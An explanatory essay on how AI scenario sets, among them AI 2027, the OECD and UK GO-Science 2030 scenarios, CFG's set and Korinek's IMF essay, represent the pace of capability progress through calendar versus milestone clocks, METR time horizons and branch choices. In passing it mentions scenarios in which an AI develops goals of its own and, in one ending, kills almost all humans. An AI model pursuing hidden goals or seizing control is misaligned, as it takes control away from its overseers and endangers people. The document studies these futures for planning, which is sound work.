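# How AI scenario sets represent the pace of capability progress

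## What is a scenario set, and what does "pace" mean in one?

A scenario is a story about how the future might unfold, which planners use to test decisions before making them. A scenario set is a group of such stories written to contrast with one another. The method is older than the current interest in artificial intelligence. The oil company Shell publishes scenarios about energy, and climate scientists work with a family of pathways for how societies and economies might develop. Writers of AI scenarios face a particular difficulty because AI itself may change a great deal within the few years a story covers. They have to decide how fast it changes, and that decision is what people usually mean by the "pace" of a scenario.

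Four works from 2025 and 2026 show the range of forms. *AI 2027* (April 2025) is a single dated storyline in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which was founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. *The future of AI* (2025), from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, contains five scenarios with two endings each. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper, sets out four trajectories that run from a stall to an acceleration. *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026), from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), describes five versions of the year 2030 that civil servants can test their policies against.

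To make the stories differ in a controlled way, writers pick very important factors whose outcomes nobody knows. Each factor is an axis, which GO-Science calls a critical uncertainty. GO-Science has six (capability, access to models, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation) and scores every scenario from 1 to 5 on each. For its first set, in 2023, GO-Science had five axes with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. Its team removed the inconsistent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the final five. CFG started from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold. These allow 512 combinations, which the team cut to about ten storylines and later to the five scenarios with their two endings.

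A branch is one of the alternative courses in a set, such as slow progress or accelerating progress. CFG's scenarios branch almost literally, because any two with the same early years share the same opening text until an event separates them.

A position on an axis has meaning only within its own set. GO-Science's lowest capability score, 1, still describes systems that write nearly all code and are well beyond those of 2026. The lowest branch in the OECD paper is a plateau, where the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. Comparing the "slow" branches of two sets therefore requires reading their descriptions first.

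### Scenarios and forecasts

A forecast attaches a probability to a claim that will turn out true or false, such as a 30% chance that a named capability exists by the end of 2028. Scenario writers mostly don't do this. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities, and GO-Science puts likelihoods outside the scope of its work. CFG considered assigning them but decided not to, because it wanted policymakers to think through each future instead of asking which was most likely. GO-Science also gives a reason of principle, distinguishing risk from deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown and calculating probabilities does not help.

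It is also hard to assign probabilities to scenarios because a detailed story is unlikely as a whole even if each part is likely. Ten independent events with an 80% chance each will all happen only about 11% of the time. A forecaster would have to assign probabilities to broad classes of futures, such as "progress continues at roughly its present rate", and those classes could not overlap if the probabilities were to add up to 100%. GO-Science's five scenarios do overlap, since it expects the real future to mix elements of several or to move from one to another.

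When a scenario set gives no probabilities, a reader with five scenarios may well treat them as equally likely or settle on the middle one. The writers have already made a rough judgement of likelihood by choosing which scenarios to include. Hobbs and colleagues are fairly open about this. They hold that the evidence is too weak to discount any of their four trajectories, and they list arguments against their own stall scenario, including that some useful algorithmic advance between 2025 and 2030 is likely, judging by past progress.

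*AI 2027* is closer to a forecast, though less so than its title suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's modal (most likely) year for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. His median, the year by which he thought the event was as likely as not to have happened, had already moved to 2028. A distribution with a long tail of late dates can have its mode before its median. Others on the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and the co-author suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. A scenario can therefore date every event without representing its writers' central estimate.

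Some documents fall short of being full scenarios or forecasts. A whitepaper by the appliedAI Institute gives European decision-makers three perspectives on the next 36 months, each with a different speed of capability growth. Its introduction describes them as projections of a single driver, not full scenarios. A projection of rising capability becomes a scenario when it also describes how people, firms and governments respond.

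### The time horizon and its doubling time

To draw such a curve, writers need a measure of capability that can keep rising for years. They usually use the time horizon, which comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the length of task at which an AI system succeeds with a stated reliability, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it.

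METR has over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them it pays skilled people to do the work and averages their successful times. It then runs the AI system on each task, typically six times, and fits a falling curve for the chance of success against human time. If *t* is the human time and *h* the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

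where β sets how steeply success drops as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* this gives one half. The 80% horizon is the point where (t/h)^β equals one quarter, and it is always shorter. For GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, METR gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes; Hobbs and colleagues give 26 minutes at 80%.

AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the system works alone for two hours. It also does not mean that half of the attempts at every two-hour task succeed. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Task length is based on how long the work takes a person with little background on the project, such as a new hire. The tasks are self-contained and can be scored automatically, while most jobs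 are messier. A METR note (2026) by one of the original study's main authors also warns against reading the numbers too precisely. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

Tasks that need judgement are another gap. METR published an update in November 2026 that included some of these tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes one in which models had to design new evaluations of AI systems. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

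The doubling time is how long the time horizon takes to double. If the horizon is H₀ today and the doubling time is *d* months, then after *m* months it is

H = H₀ × 2^(m/d)

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or about seven and a half doublings in 35 months, which gives a doubling time of about 4.7 months. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Using the low end instead of 12 hours gives a doubling time of about 5.6 months, and using the high end gives about 3.5 months.

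Small differences in doubling time compound. METR's author estimates that the long-run trend is one doubling every six to seven months. Over four years, a doubling time of seven months multiplies the horizon by about 116, and a doubling time of four months multiplies it by 4,096. A scenario writer who extends the trend to 2030 can therefore get very different results from doubling times that can barely be distinguished using the data. The measure also loses its meaning at very long horizons, because METR's tasks are self-contained while most human projects that last months involve other people. Hobbs and colleagues stop their extrapolation at one-month tasks for a similar reason.

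### The choices inside "pace"

Suppose two writers agree that AI will have a 50% time horizon of 160 hours, about one working month, at the end of 2030, but disagree about the path to that point. The numbers are invented and chosen to be easy to double.

| End of year | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 2027 | 20 hours | 10 hours |
| 2028 | 40 hours | 10 hours |
| 2029 | 80 hours | 20 hours |
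| 2030 | 160 hours | 160 hours |

The two stories have the same AI capability at the end of 2030. A milestone is a capability that the writers define closely enough to say whether AI has reached it, such as a horizon of 40 hours, or one working week. In Story A, AI reaches that milestone at the end of 2028 and a month-long horizon of 160 hours two years later. In Story B, the horizon changes little until 2029, then doubles every four months, passing 40 hours at the end of April 2030 and reaching 160 hours eight months later. A government has two years in Story A, but eight months in Story B, to get used to AI that can do a week's work before it meets AI that can do a month's. If each trend holds, the horizon at the end of 2031 is 320 hours in Story A and 1,280 in Story B.

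The word "pace" covers several decisions in a scenario set. The arrival date is when the milestone first appears. Takeoff speed is how quickly capabilities rise from there, which writers usually express as the time between two milestones. People call a scenario "slow" if the milestone arrives late or if takeoff is slow, which is confusing for a scenario like Story B, where the milestone arrives late but takeoff is fast.

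Whether readers notice the pace of progress depends on how the scenarios mark time. *AI 2027* and CFG's scenarios use a calendar clock, which ties events to months or years, so readers can see the path. The GO-Science and OECD scenarios describe a snapshot year, 2030, and mention the path only in passing. Scenarios can also use a milestone clock, which dates events by their distance from a milestone ("eight months after AI can do a week's work"), regardless of the year.

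The invented pair has a real counterpart in GO-Science's set. Two of its scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, have the same capability score of 3 and nearly identical capability descriptions. In the first, AI can automate most of what a remote worker does "by 2030"; in the second, "from 2029 onwards". Unemployment stays stable in the first and climbs to recession levels in the second. The earlier date can't be credited with all of that difference, because the scenarios also differ on every other axis, and "by 2030" could include 2029. The timings differ, but this pair can't be used to measure the effect.

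Both stories in the table also treat capability as a single number, although AI ability varies by task. METR's author notes that time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. Hobbs and colleagues therefore rate each trajectory on nine separate abilities, from language to physical manipulation. GO-Science gives one capability score and describes the unevenness in the text.

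Finally, scenario writers have to decide whether the pace of capability progress determines the other outcomes in a scenario. CFG left AI adoption and job losses out of its nine core questions because it judged that they largely follow from what the systems can do and who builds them. GO-Science gives adoption and labour displacement their own axes but generally assumes that higher capability brings higher adoption, while acknowledging that legal, organisational or cultural barriers could prevent this. Economic outcomes can also affect pace. Hobbs and colleagues point out that if firms adopt AI and productivity lags, investors may put less money into the next generation of systems, which would slow progress.

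## Should a scenario's clock count calendar years or milestones?

Scenario writers will get some dates wrong, and their choice of clock determines how much of the scenario those errors affect. On a calendar clock, one wrong date for a capability's arrival can make everything after it wrong. A milestone clock counts from the capability's arrival, whenever that comes. Writers who use a snapshot year fix one date and vary what AI can do by then.

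### The calendar clock

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* runs in chronological order, and its writers drafted it that way. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next one, and so on to an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. Chapters cover several months each until the end of 2026 and single months from January 2027. A panel beside the text gives figures for each date. At the end of 2026, for example, AI uses 38 gigawatts (GW) of power worldwide, and OpenBrain, the fictional leading company, has earned $35 billion that year.

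Writing a scenario month by month can make it too calm. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote one such scenario, explained why in episode 50 of the AI risk podcast AXRP (2026). If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the most likely next step will leave it out every time, yet it has an 84% chance of happening at least once in five years. Lifland thinks his team probably didn't correct for this enough.

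CFG lists the assumptions behind each story, then tells the story in dated periods of uneven length. Its Plateau scenario, in which AI hits technical limits, has two endings, both starting in mid-2027. In one, progress fades, and a single entry covers everything up to early 2029. In the other, a breakthrough leads to a wave of cybercrime, and five entries cover about two years. A reader can tell from the headings alone which future is moving faster.

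### The snapshot year

Scenario writers build a snapshot, such as GO-Science's or the OECD's picture of 2030, by fixing the year, deciding the highest and lowest plausible outcomes for that year on each axis, and filling in scenarios between them. GO-Science chose this method because descriptions of particular AI models go out of date quickly, while outcomes such as which cognitive tasks people still do better than AI stay relevant for longer. Hobbs and colleagues name their four levels Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates, and give possible variations on each.

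Setting every scenario in the same year makes them easy to compare. A health ministry can take the population, hospitals and budget it expects in 2030 and ask how each level of AI would affect them. If AI develops more slowly than expected, the ministry can turn to a scenario in the same set with less capable AI.

But the snapshot leaves out what happens after its date. Suppose AI that can do most remote work arrives in January 2029 in one future and in December 2030 in another. A snapshot of the end of 2030 shows nearly two years of consequences in the first future and almost none in the second, though the second may catch up by 2032. GO-Science partly deals with this by giving each scenario an outlook to 2040. In the outlook for Slow Burn, its slowest scenario, GO-Science warns that slow progress could leave institutions more exposed to a sudden breakthrough later.

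The year also gets closer with each edition. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, from the set built in 2023, looked seven years ahead. The 2026 set still uses 2030, so its scenarios have only four years in which to diverge.

### The milestone clock

Perhaps the best-known example is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It describes the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. Amodei thought this could happen as early as 2026 or take much longer, but for the essay he assumed only that it would happen reasonably soon.

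His clock starts when powerful AI arrives, so he defines the term. Powerful AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use a computer in all the ways a person working remotely can, including directing laboratory equipment, and it can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

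Calendar time still matters after the milestone. Amodei guesses that powerful AI could make important discoveries in biology at least ten times faster, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten, but he is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one. Cells take time to grow, many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones, and even a quick drug approval takes about a year. More copies of the AI can run more experiments at once, but a chain of experiments that depend on each other still takes some minimum time. He also lists missing data, unpredictable systems, laws and human habits as limits on what intelligence can speed up.

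The AI Futures Project uses a sequence of milestones in place of a single one. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will reach each of them, gives these definitions:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Do all the coding at a company building advanced AI, replacing its entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Do all AI research and development, making human researchers obsolete |
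| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Exceed the company's best human researcher by twice the gap between its best and its median researcher |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) | Exceed the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

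To get from Automated Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher, AI has to gain what the project calls research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The project estimates the time for this step and the later ones separately. It calls its translation from research ability into general ability very rough, so its estimates for the TED-AI and ASI milestones are less well supported than those for the research milestones.

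Two of the definitions measure AI by gaps in ability between people. On an invented scale where the median researcher scores 50 and the best scores 80, a Superintelligent AI Researcher scores 140, which is 60 points above the best, or twice the gap between the best and the median. Applying the definition would require a real scale of research ability on which 30 points means the same amount everywhere, including above the best human. No such scale exists, so the AI Futures Project has to estimate this.

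### What climate scientists do

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has a similar problem with dates, because climate models run on different pathways of future emissions reach a given temperature in different decades. Its Sixth Assessment Report, published from 2021, therefore organises many impacts by global warming level, such as 1.5, 2, 3 or 4 °C above the 1850–1900 average. For each model run, researchers find the first 20-year period whose average warming reaches the level, look at the regional climate in those years, and combine the results across pathways.

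At 2 °C of warming, an extreme heat event that came once a decade in 1850–1900 would come about 5.6 times a decade. The first 20-year period to average 2 °C is 2043–2062 on the IPCC's intermediate pathway and 2032–2051 on its highest. A better estimate of future emissions would change the date but not the finding about heat, which is the same on both pathways.

This works because many kinds of weather follow global temperature closely, whatever route the temperature took. But sea level depends on how long the world has been warm, because seas keep rising for centuries after temperatures stop rising. The harm from a heatwave depends on how many people live in its path and whether they have cooling, both of which vary with the year, so the IPCC needs separate assumptions about society to estimate it.

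AI scenario writers can borrow the layout, but they have no measure of progress as reliable as the temperature record. Several groups compile global temperature records that agree closely, and the IPCC puts warming in 2011–2020 at 1.09 °C, with a range of 0.95 to 1.20. The closest equivalent for AI is METR's time horizon, which has a far wider margin of error. Even a precise time horizon would leave out much of what Amodei and the AI Futures Project mean by their milestones.

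Climate scientists also have a rule for deciding when the world has reached a warming level. The IPCC uses a 20-year average, so a single year above 1.5 °C, as 2024 probably was, doesn't count. This prevents arguments about individual hot years but delays confirmation. A similar delay would make such a rule useless for AI, because the five to ten years Amodei describes would end before anyone could confirm their start.

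### Moving *AI 2027* by four years

*AI 2027* can show how a scenario changes when its clock counts milestones instead of calendar years. In Lifland's summary for AXRP, AI approaches full automation of coding in early 2027. The other dates can then be measured from that point, M. The last column moves M four years later, to early 2031. That is a realistic error to test, because the AI Futures Project lengthened its own forecast for full coding automation by about three to five years between April and December 2025.

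| Event in the story | Original date | Distance from M | Date if M is early 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants appear but are unreliable | Mid-2025 | 20 months before | Still mid-2025 |
| China's government pools the country's AI research | Mid-2026 | 8 months before | Mid-2030 |
| Full automation of coding | Early 2027 | M | Early 2031 |
| China steals the leading company's AI model | Early 2027 | About M | Early 2031 |
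| Superintelligence | About the end of 2027 | About a year after | About the end of 2031 |
| AI-run industry grows explosively | 2028 | 1 to 2 years after | 2032 |
| AI kills almost all humans, in one ending | 2030 | 3 years or more after | 2034 |

Most of the rows move together because each event is a response to what AI can do. The top row can't move because it covers the past. The run-up to M therefore stretches from 20 months to more than five years, and the writers would have to fill the extra time.

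Shifting a scenario's milestones doesn't move election dates. In the original, M comes about 21 months before the US presidential election of November 2028, and in the shifted version it comes about 21 months before the election of November 2032. These intervals match only because the shift is exactly one presidential term. A five-year shift would put M in the middle of a campaign. Even with the four-year shift, there will be a different president, because the constitution bars the current one from being elected again. The intervals also don't match in countries with other election cycles. France elects a president in April 2027, a month or two after the original M, and next in 2032, about a year after the shifted one.

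Some treaties depend on milestones, but existing agreements keep their own timetables. In the story, the US and China make a deal over their AI systems because of what AI has become, so the deal's date moves with M. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, countries submit new plans every five years, whatever the state of AI. The 2030 round would come about three years after M in the original story and shortly before it in the shifted one, when governments might still be planning energy supplies without AI that can automate coding.

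Chip plants take years to build, and companies start building them long before anyone reaches M. The AI Futures Project puts Chinese-made chips about three years behind the best American and Taiwanese designs, and gives China about 12% of the world's computing power for AI in 2026. If the lag stays at three years, China's chips match the best designs of 2024 in 2027 and those of 2028 in 2031. China's share of computing power in 2031 needs a separate estimate, because it depends on plants that would have opened too late for the original scenario.

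Power supply also grows on its own schedule. If AI's 38 GW grew by 30% a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would reach about 109 GW four years later. AI that automated coding in 2031 would then have almost three times as much power available as AI that did so in 2027, probably with more efficient chips. Companies could run many more copies, which might speed up everything after M. Amodei's milestone includes the same calendar assumption, since his figure of millions of copies matches the computing clusters he expected to exist by about 2027.

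Moving the dates in the table may therefore mean changing the story's events too. China steals the model in *AI 2027* partly because OpenBrain's security is weak, and four more years might be enough to fix that. Without the theft, the Chinese project would be further behind, and OpenBrain's oversight committee would face less pressure to keep racing when it votes on whether to slow down after warning signs that the company's AI has goals of its own. The story's two endings depend on that vote. Lifland told AXRP that the computing figures were fairly easy to adjust late in the project, but that moving the main events to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work, so the team made few such changes.

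### What the dates are worth

Dates make a story easier to imagine and to check. Lifland says the aim was partly to reach a wide audience, and that a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument. A civil servant who reads that coding jobs disappear in 2027 can compare that date with the length of a training course or a spending plan. The AI Futures Project also wanted people to be able to check in a few years who was right. For example, anyone can compare the $35 billion in revenue the scenario gives OpenBrain for 2026 with the leading company's actual revenue that year.

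Amodei's essay gives readers much less to check, because nobody can test his forecast for biology until five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. But changes to his timetable hardly affect the forecast. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported his new estimate that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, which put the earliest arrival in 2027, a year later than he had suggested in 2024. *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats his old definition of powerful AI, and he could leave his account of what follows its arrival unchanged. The dates he had derived from that account need only a small correction. In 2024 he wrote that the medical advances might come 7 to 12 years from then, in 2031 to 2036. If powerful AI arrives in 2027 or 2028, the same arithmetic gives 2032 to 2038.

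A milestone clock protects a scenario only against a wrong arrival date. Amodei may still be wrong that biology would speed up tenfold, and the AI Futures Project may be wrong about the order of its milestones. That order would be wrong if, for example, AI became a top-class researcher while people still had to do much of the coding.

The protection also depends on people agreeing when the clock starts. The AI Futures Project points to a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Amodei's definition is more specific than most, but it has several parts, and AI may meet them at different times. If AI met the first part in 2027 and the last in 2030, someone counting five to ten years could arrive at any date from 2032 to 2040. A writer whose predictions weren't coming true could also argue that AI hadn't reached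 the milestone yet.

Outsiders could have trouble telling when AI has reached the Automated Coder milestone, because it is defined by whether AI *could* replace a company's programmers. A company might keep 50 engineers to check the code because its customers or lawyers insisted, even if it didn't need them. A company may also reach the milestone in private, and the public could learn of it months later. For *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* used an earlier milestone, the superhuman coder, and estimated when the leading company would develop one internally.

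A writer can reduce these problems by choosing a narrower event and saying who will judge it. For example, "METR measures a 50% time horizon of 40 hours" is easier to settle than "powerful AI". But it is also less important, because AI could pass that mark while most office work stayed the same. Milestones that are easier to check are usually less informative about the changes in society the scenario is about.

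### Mixed clocks

Most scenario sets use both calendar years and milestones. GO-Science's picture of 2030 dates some events, such as a market correction in 2028 and AI that beats experts "from 2029 onwards". In CFG's cybercrime ending, a second company matches the first company's breakthrough four months later, an interval that would stay the same if the breakthrough came in a different year. *AI 2027* has monthly chapters but also uses milestones, since Lifland says the team's forecast of takeoff speed helped set the time between coding automation, research automation and superintelligence.

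The AI Futures Project's forecast gives a good reason to switch from calendar dates to milestones partway through a scenario. The project considers its forecast much better grounded up to the end of 2026, because until then it could mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing people at everything during 2027, but the project thought this could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. It could have used calendar dates until the end of 2026 and then counted months from the automation of coding. Readers could still have checked the 2026 figures, and the months with the least evidence behind them would have looked less precise. However, the story would have been less compelling and would probably have had fewer readers.

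The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040*, makes the date of a milestone part of the plot. Superintelligence would arrive in 2030, but the US and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040. The writers recommend this course but don't claim to predict it. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the story begins on a timeline similar to that of *AI 2027*. The plot also follows the US election calendar, with both presidential candidates trying out "increasingly dramatic ideas" about AI during the 2028 campaign. If superintelligence were due in 2034 instead, that campaign would come six years before it. Voters might then care much less about AI, and the agreement might have to wait for another president.

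The AI Futures Project's home page displays the team's probabilities for when AI will fully automate software engineering next to the timelines of the five plans in *AI 2040*. Unlike a single storyline, this shows readers how likely the team thinks it is that the milestone will come earlier or later than the plans allow for.

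## Which speeds of progress do scenario sets depict?

Most scenario sets depict two to four speeds of AI progress, from a halt or slowdown to a sharp acceleration. The OECD, UK and CFG sets all describe the years around 2030. An older set, *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future* (Korinek, 2023), looks further ahead. This essay, written for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by a University of Virginia economist, lays out three futures, two of which lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Korinek defines AGI as AI that can perform all human work tasks.

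| Set | Horizon | Branches | What separates them | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues (OECD) | 2030 | Progress Stalls, Slows, Continues, Accelerates | How progress up to 2030 compares with that of recent years | None |
| GO-Science | 2030, with outlooks to 2040 | Progress has slowed, continued or taken off | How AI compares with people at cognitive tasks | None |
| CFG | 2029 to 2032, depending on the scenario | Gradual (Plateau, Big AI) or fast (Diplomacy, Arms Race, Take-off) | Whether AI automates AI research | None |
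| Korinek | About 2043 | Business as usual, AGI in 20 years, AGI in five years | Whether and when AI can do all human work | Each above 10% |

### What AI can do in each branch

Hobbs and colleagues describe the OECD's scenarios by the work AI can do in 2030 and the help it needs. In Progress Stalls, AI quickly finishes tasks that take people hours, but someone has to write detailed prompts, supply context and check for invented facts. In Progress Slows, it is a useful assistant for jobs that take hours or days, as long as people define the job clearly and review the important decisions. In Progress Continues, it can follow general directions to complete professional computer tasks that would take a person about a month. In Progress Accelerates, it matches or beats people at most or all mental abilities and can revise its strategy when circumstances change.

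In the Progress Continues scenario, AI keeps improving at the same rate, so it changes as much between 2025 and 2030 as it did between 2020 and 2025, a period that ended with AI systems reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The name is easy to misread as "no change", so a ministry could choose this scenario without realizing that it involves very large changes in AI.

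Each OECD branch also comes with a historical analogue. Passenger aircraft speeds rose sharply from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because flying faster was impractical. Scientists discovered many antibiotics between the 1940s and the 1960s, then fewer as they exhausted the easy finds. Computer chips doubled in power roughly every two years for five decades. The cost of reading DNA fell faster and faster between 2000 and 2020 as new methods arrived. These cases show that technologies have followed all four patterns, but not how often each pattern occurs, because the cases were chosen to fit the branches.

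GO-Science defines its three trajectories by comparing AI with people. In Trajectory 1, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, while people remain better at strategy, negotiation and judgement calls about values. In Trajectory 2, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can do most of what a remote worker does. In Trajectory 3, it outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Slow Burn and Open Frontier follow Trajectory 1, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy follow Trajectory 2, and only Take-Off follows Trajectory 3. The scenarios score 1, 3 or 5 for capability, never 2 or 4.

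Both sets mention how long a person would need for the tasks AI can do, which gives a rough way to line them up.

| Human working time of the tasks AI can do in 2030 | OECD branch | UK trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Stalls | No equivalent |
| Days | Slows | 1 |
| About a month, or longer in the UK set | Continues | 2 |
| Any length | Accelerates | 3 |

The match is loose, partly because GO-Science's "days" apply to fields such as coding, where a computer can check the answer. But both sets distinguish their fastest branch from the one below in the same way. In Trajectory 2, AI does a large share of AI research, but returns diminish because computing power and good data run short, whereas in Trajectory 3 automated research sets off rapid self-improvement.

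The evidence on this point was mixed when Hobbs and colleagues reviewed it in 2025. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, programmers with AI assistants completed 26% more tasks. In another trial, experienced developers working in their area of expertise were about 20% slower with AI, although they believed it had sped them up. These trials tested the tools of the time, so they are weak evidence of how much later systems help. Even a very good AI programmer might not speed up research much if energy or computing power for experiments is the bottleneck.

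CFG defines the speed of progress partly by its cause. In its fast scenarios, AI automates AI research and drives rapid progress towards fully autonomous, general-purpose agents. In its gradual scenarios, progress levels off and companies turn to narrower products. In Plateau, developers run short of high-quality data, and using more computing power to train models brings little improvement. Big AI is also gradual, and its agents are highly capable but still need human oversight. This definition leaves no obvious place for a future in which human researchers keep up fast progress without much help from AI.

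CFG also roughly quantified the difference between gradual and fast scenarios using RE-Bench, a METR test of AI research skills on which a score of 1 matches a strong reference solution. The best AI score in 2024 was 0.75. CFG assumed gains of about 0.05 to 0.1 a year in gradual scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 a year in fast ones. Scores would then reach 0.95 to 1.15 by 2028 in a gradual scenario and 1.55 to 1.75 in a fast one. CFG expects scores to stop being informative near 1.7 and presents the figures only as illustrations. It also interrupts some of its fast scenarios, such as Diplomacy, in which a major AI incident sharply slows the growth of training runs.

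Korinek's scenarios differ more in when AGI arrives than in how AI progresses towards it. In "business as usual", AI automates a range of cognitive tasks, and displaced workers move into new jobs that are on average more productive. In his "baseline" scenario, AI advances gradually over 20 years until it can do all human work, which devalues labour. In his "aggressive" scenario, AI reaches the same point in five years. Counting from December 2023, AGI arrives in about 2043 in the baseline scenario and about 2028 in the aggressive one. His slides in the Joint Vienna Institute's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024) shortened the fast case to three to five years. Counting from October 2024, that is late 2027 to late 2029, so the expected date barely changed.

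### How slow is the slowest branch?

GO-Science tells readers to interpret the ends of its scales relative to the present and to the time left until 2030. A 1 for adoption still means widespread use of AI, and a 5 for security still includes some malicious use. Systems that score 1 for capability are well beyond those of 2026. They can act as a competent assistant on well-defined tasks, deal with people and services on a user's behalf, and contribute to drug discovery. But they sometimes need a person to step in, and they struggle with original ideas and open-ended work.

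The closest scenario in the 2023 set was called AI Disappoints. GO-Science now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, so it renamed the scenario Slow Burn. Even if research slowed a great deal, companies could still find new ways to build existing systems into products.

The UK's slow trajectory also slows late, with progress continuing until 2028 in both of its scenarios. In Slow Burn, limits on computing power, data and current model designs then slow it. In Open Frontier, geopolitical conflict does so by disrupting the supply of chips. In Hobbs and colleagues' slow future, progress stalls or slows soon after 2025. The two "slow" futures therefore differ by about three years of rapid improvement, even though both describe 2030.

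This affects what a planner can test. Suppose a department wants to close a call centre in 2029 because it expects AI to answer the calls. In all five UK scenarios, AI is at least a competent assistant that can talk to people, so the plan may look technically sound in each. To test what happens if the technology isn't ready, the department would need a scenario in which AI stays roughly as it is. The OECD's stall scenario comes closest, but its software time horizon of four hours in 2030 is about a third of what METR had already measured by February 2026.

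GO-Science has a fair reason for leaving out a full stall, since it concluded that AI capabilities will keep increasing, and a set has room for only a few scenarios. However, some of the experts the OECD consulted thought a halt was plausible. Both of GO-Science's slow scenarios also include a market correction in 2028, and such a correction could cut off the investment behind further progress. A stall at the 2026 level would also be easy to add, because the scenario could describe existing systems.

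### How the writers chose their branches

Hobbs and colleagues reviewed research, interviewed nine experts, used standard foresight methods and extrapolated past trends. They used the trends to make the branches more concrete, not to generate them. The experts came from four continents and were mostly professors of computer science or robotics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures then reviewed the drafts.

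GO-Science drew on more than 70 experts for its original set. When they voted on the shortlist, they chose the combinations that seemed the most diverse and informative, rather than the most likely. For the 2026 edition, GO-Science kept the method, updated the evidence, and tested the stories in workshops and peer review. It added the Augmented Growth scenario partly to balance risks with opportunities.

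CFG began with 25 factors and kept nine, mainly by removing those that were causes or consequences of the others. One rejected factor concerned speed. In this "discontinuous take-off", a developer goes from automating half of AI research to superintelligence in under a month. CFG decided that it would mainly raise the risk of AI systems with the wrong goals. CFG also removed combinations it considered inconsistent, such as an arms race between the US and China without automated AI research. Twenty experts commented on the drafts, and CFG excluded people with direct industry ties.

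CFG left out the combination of powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse because it judged futures with misuse more useful to policymakers, not because it thought that combination was unlikely. This is reasonable for a planning tool, but it means the share of CFG's scenarios that go badly doesn't indicate how likely things are to go badly.

The sets also share many contributors. Hobbs and Docherty, who co-wrote the OECD paper, contributed to CFG's scenarios, as did Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project. Hobbs and Korinek were among the outside experts who advised GO-Science or reviewed its work. CFG took its upper estimates of training runs partly from *AI 2027*. So when several sets depict similar slow, steady and accelerating paths, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had written them.

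### Should the branches have probabilities?

The OECD paper gives none because its experts had little confidence in their own predictions and disagreed widely. Some thought superintelligence by 2030 was plausible, while others doubted that AI would reach human level even within decades. GO-Science goes further, citing deep uncertainty.

Practical arguments also support this position. A figure such as 15% would look much firmer than it was if it came from nine interviews rather than a survey. Officials might ignore any branch with a low probability, though a 10% chance of losing control of critical systems deserves attention. Some uses don't need probabilities at all. For example, a department that only wants to know where its plan fails can test it against each scenario.

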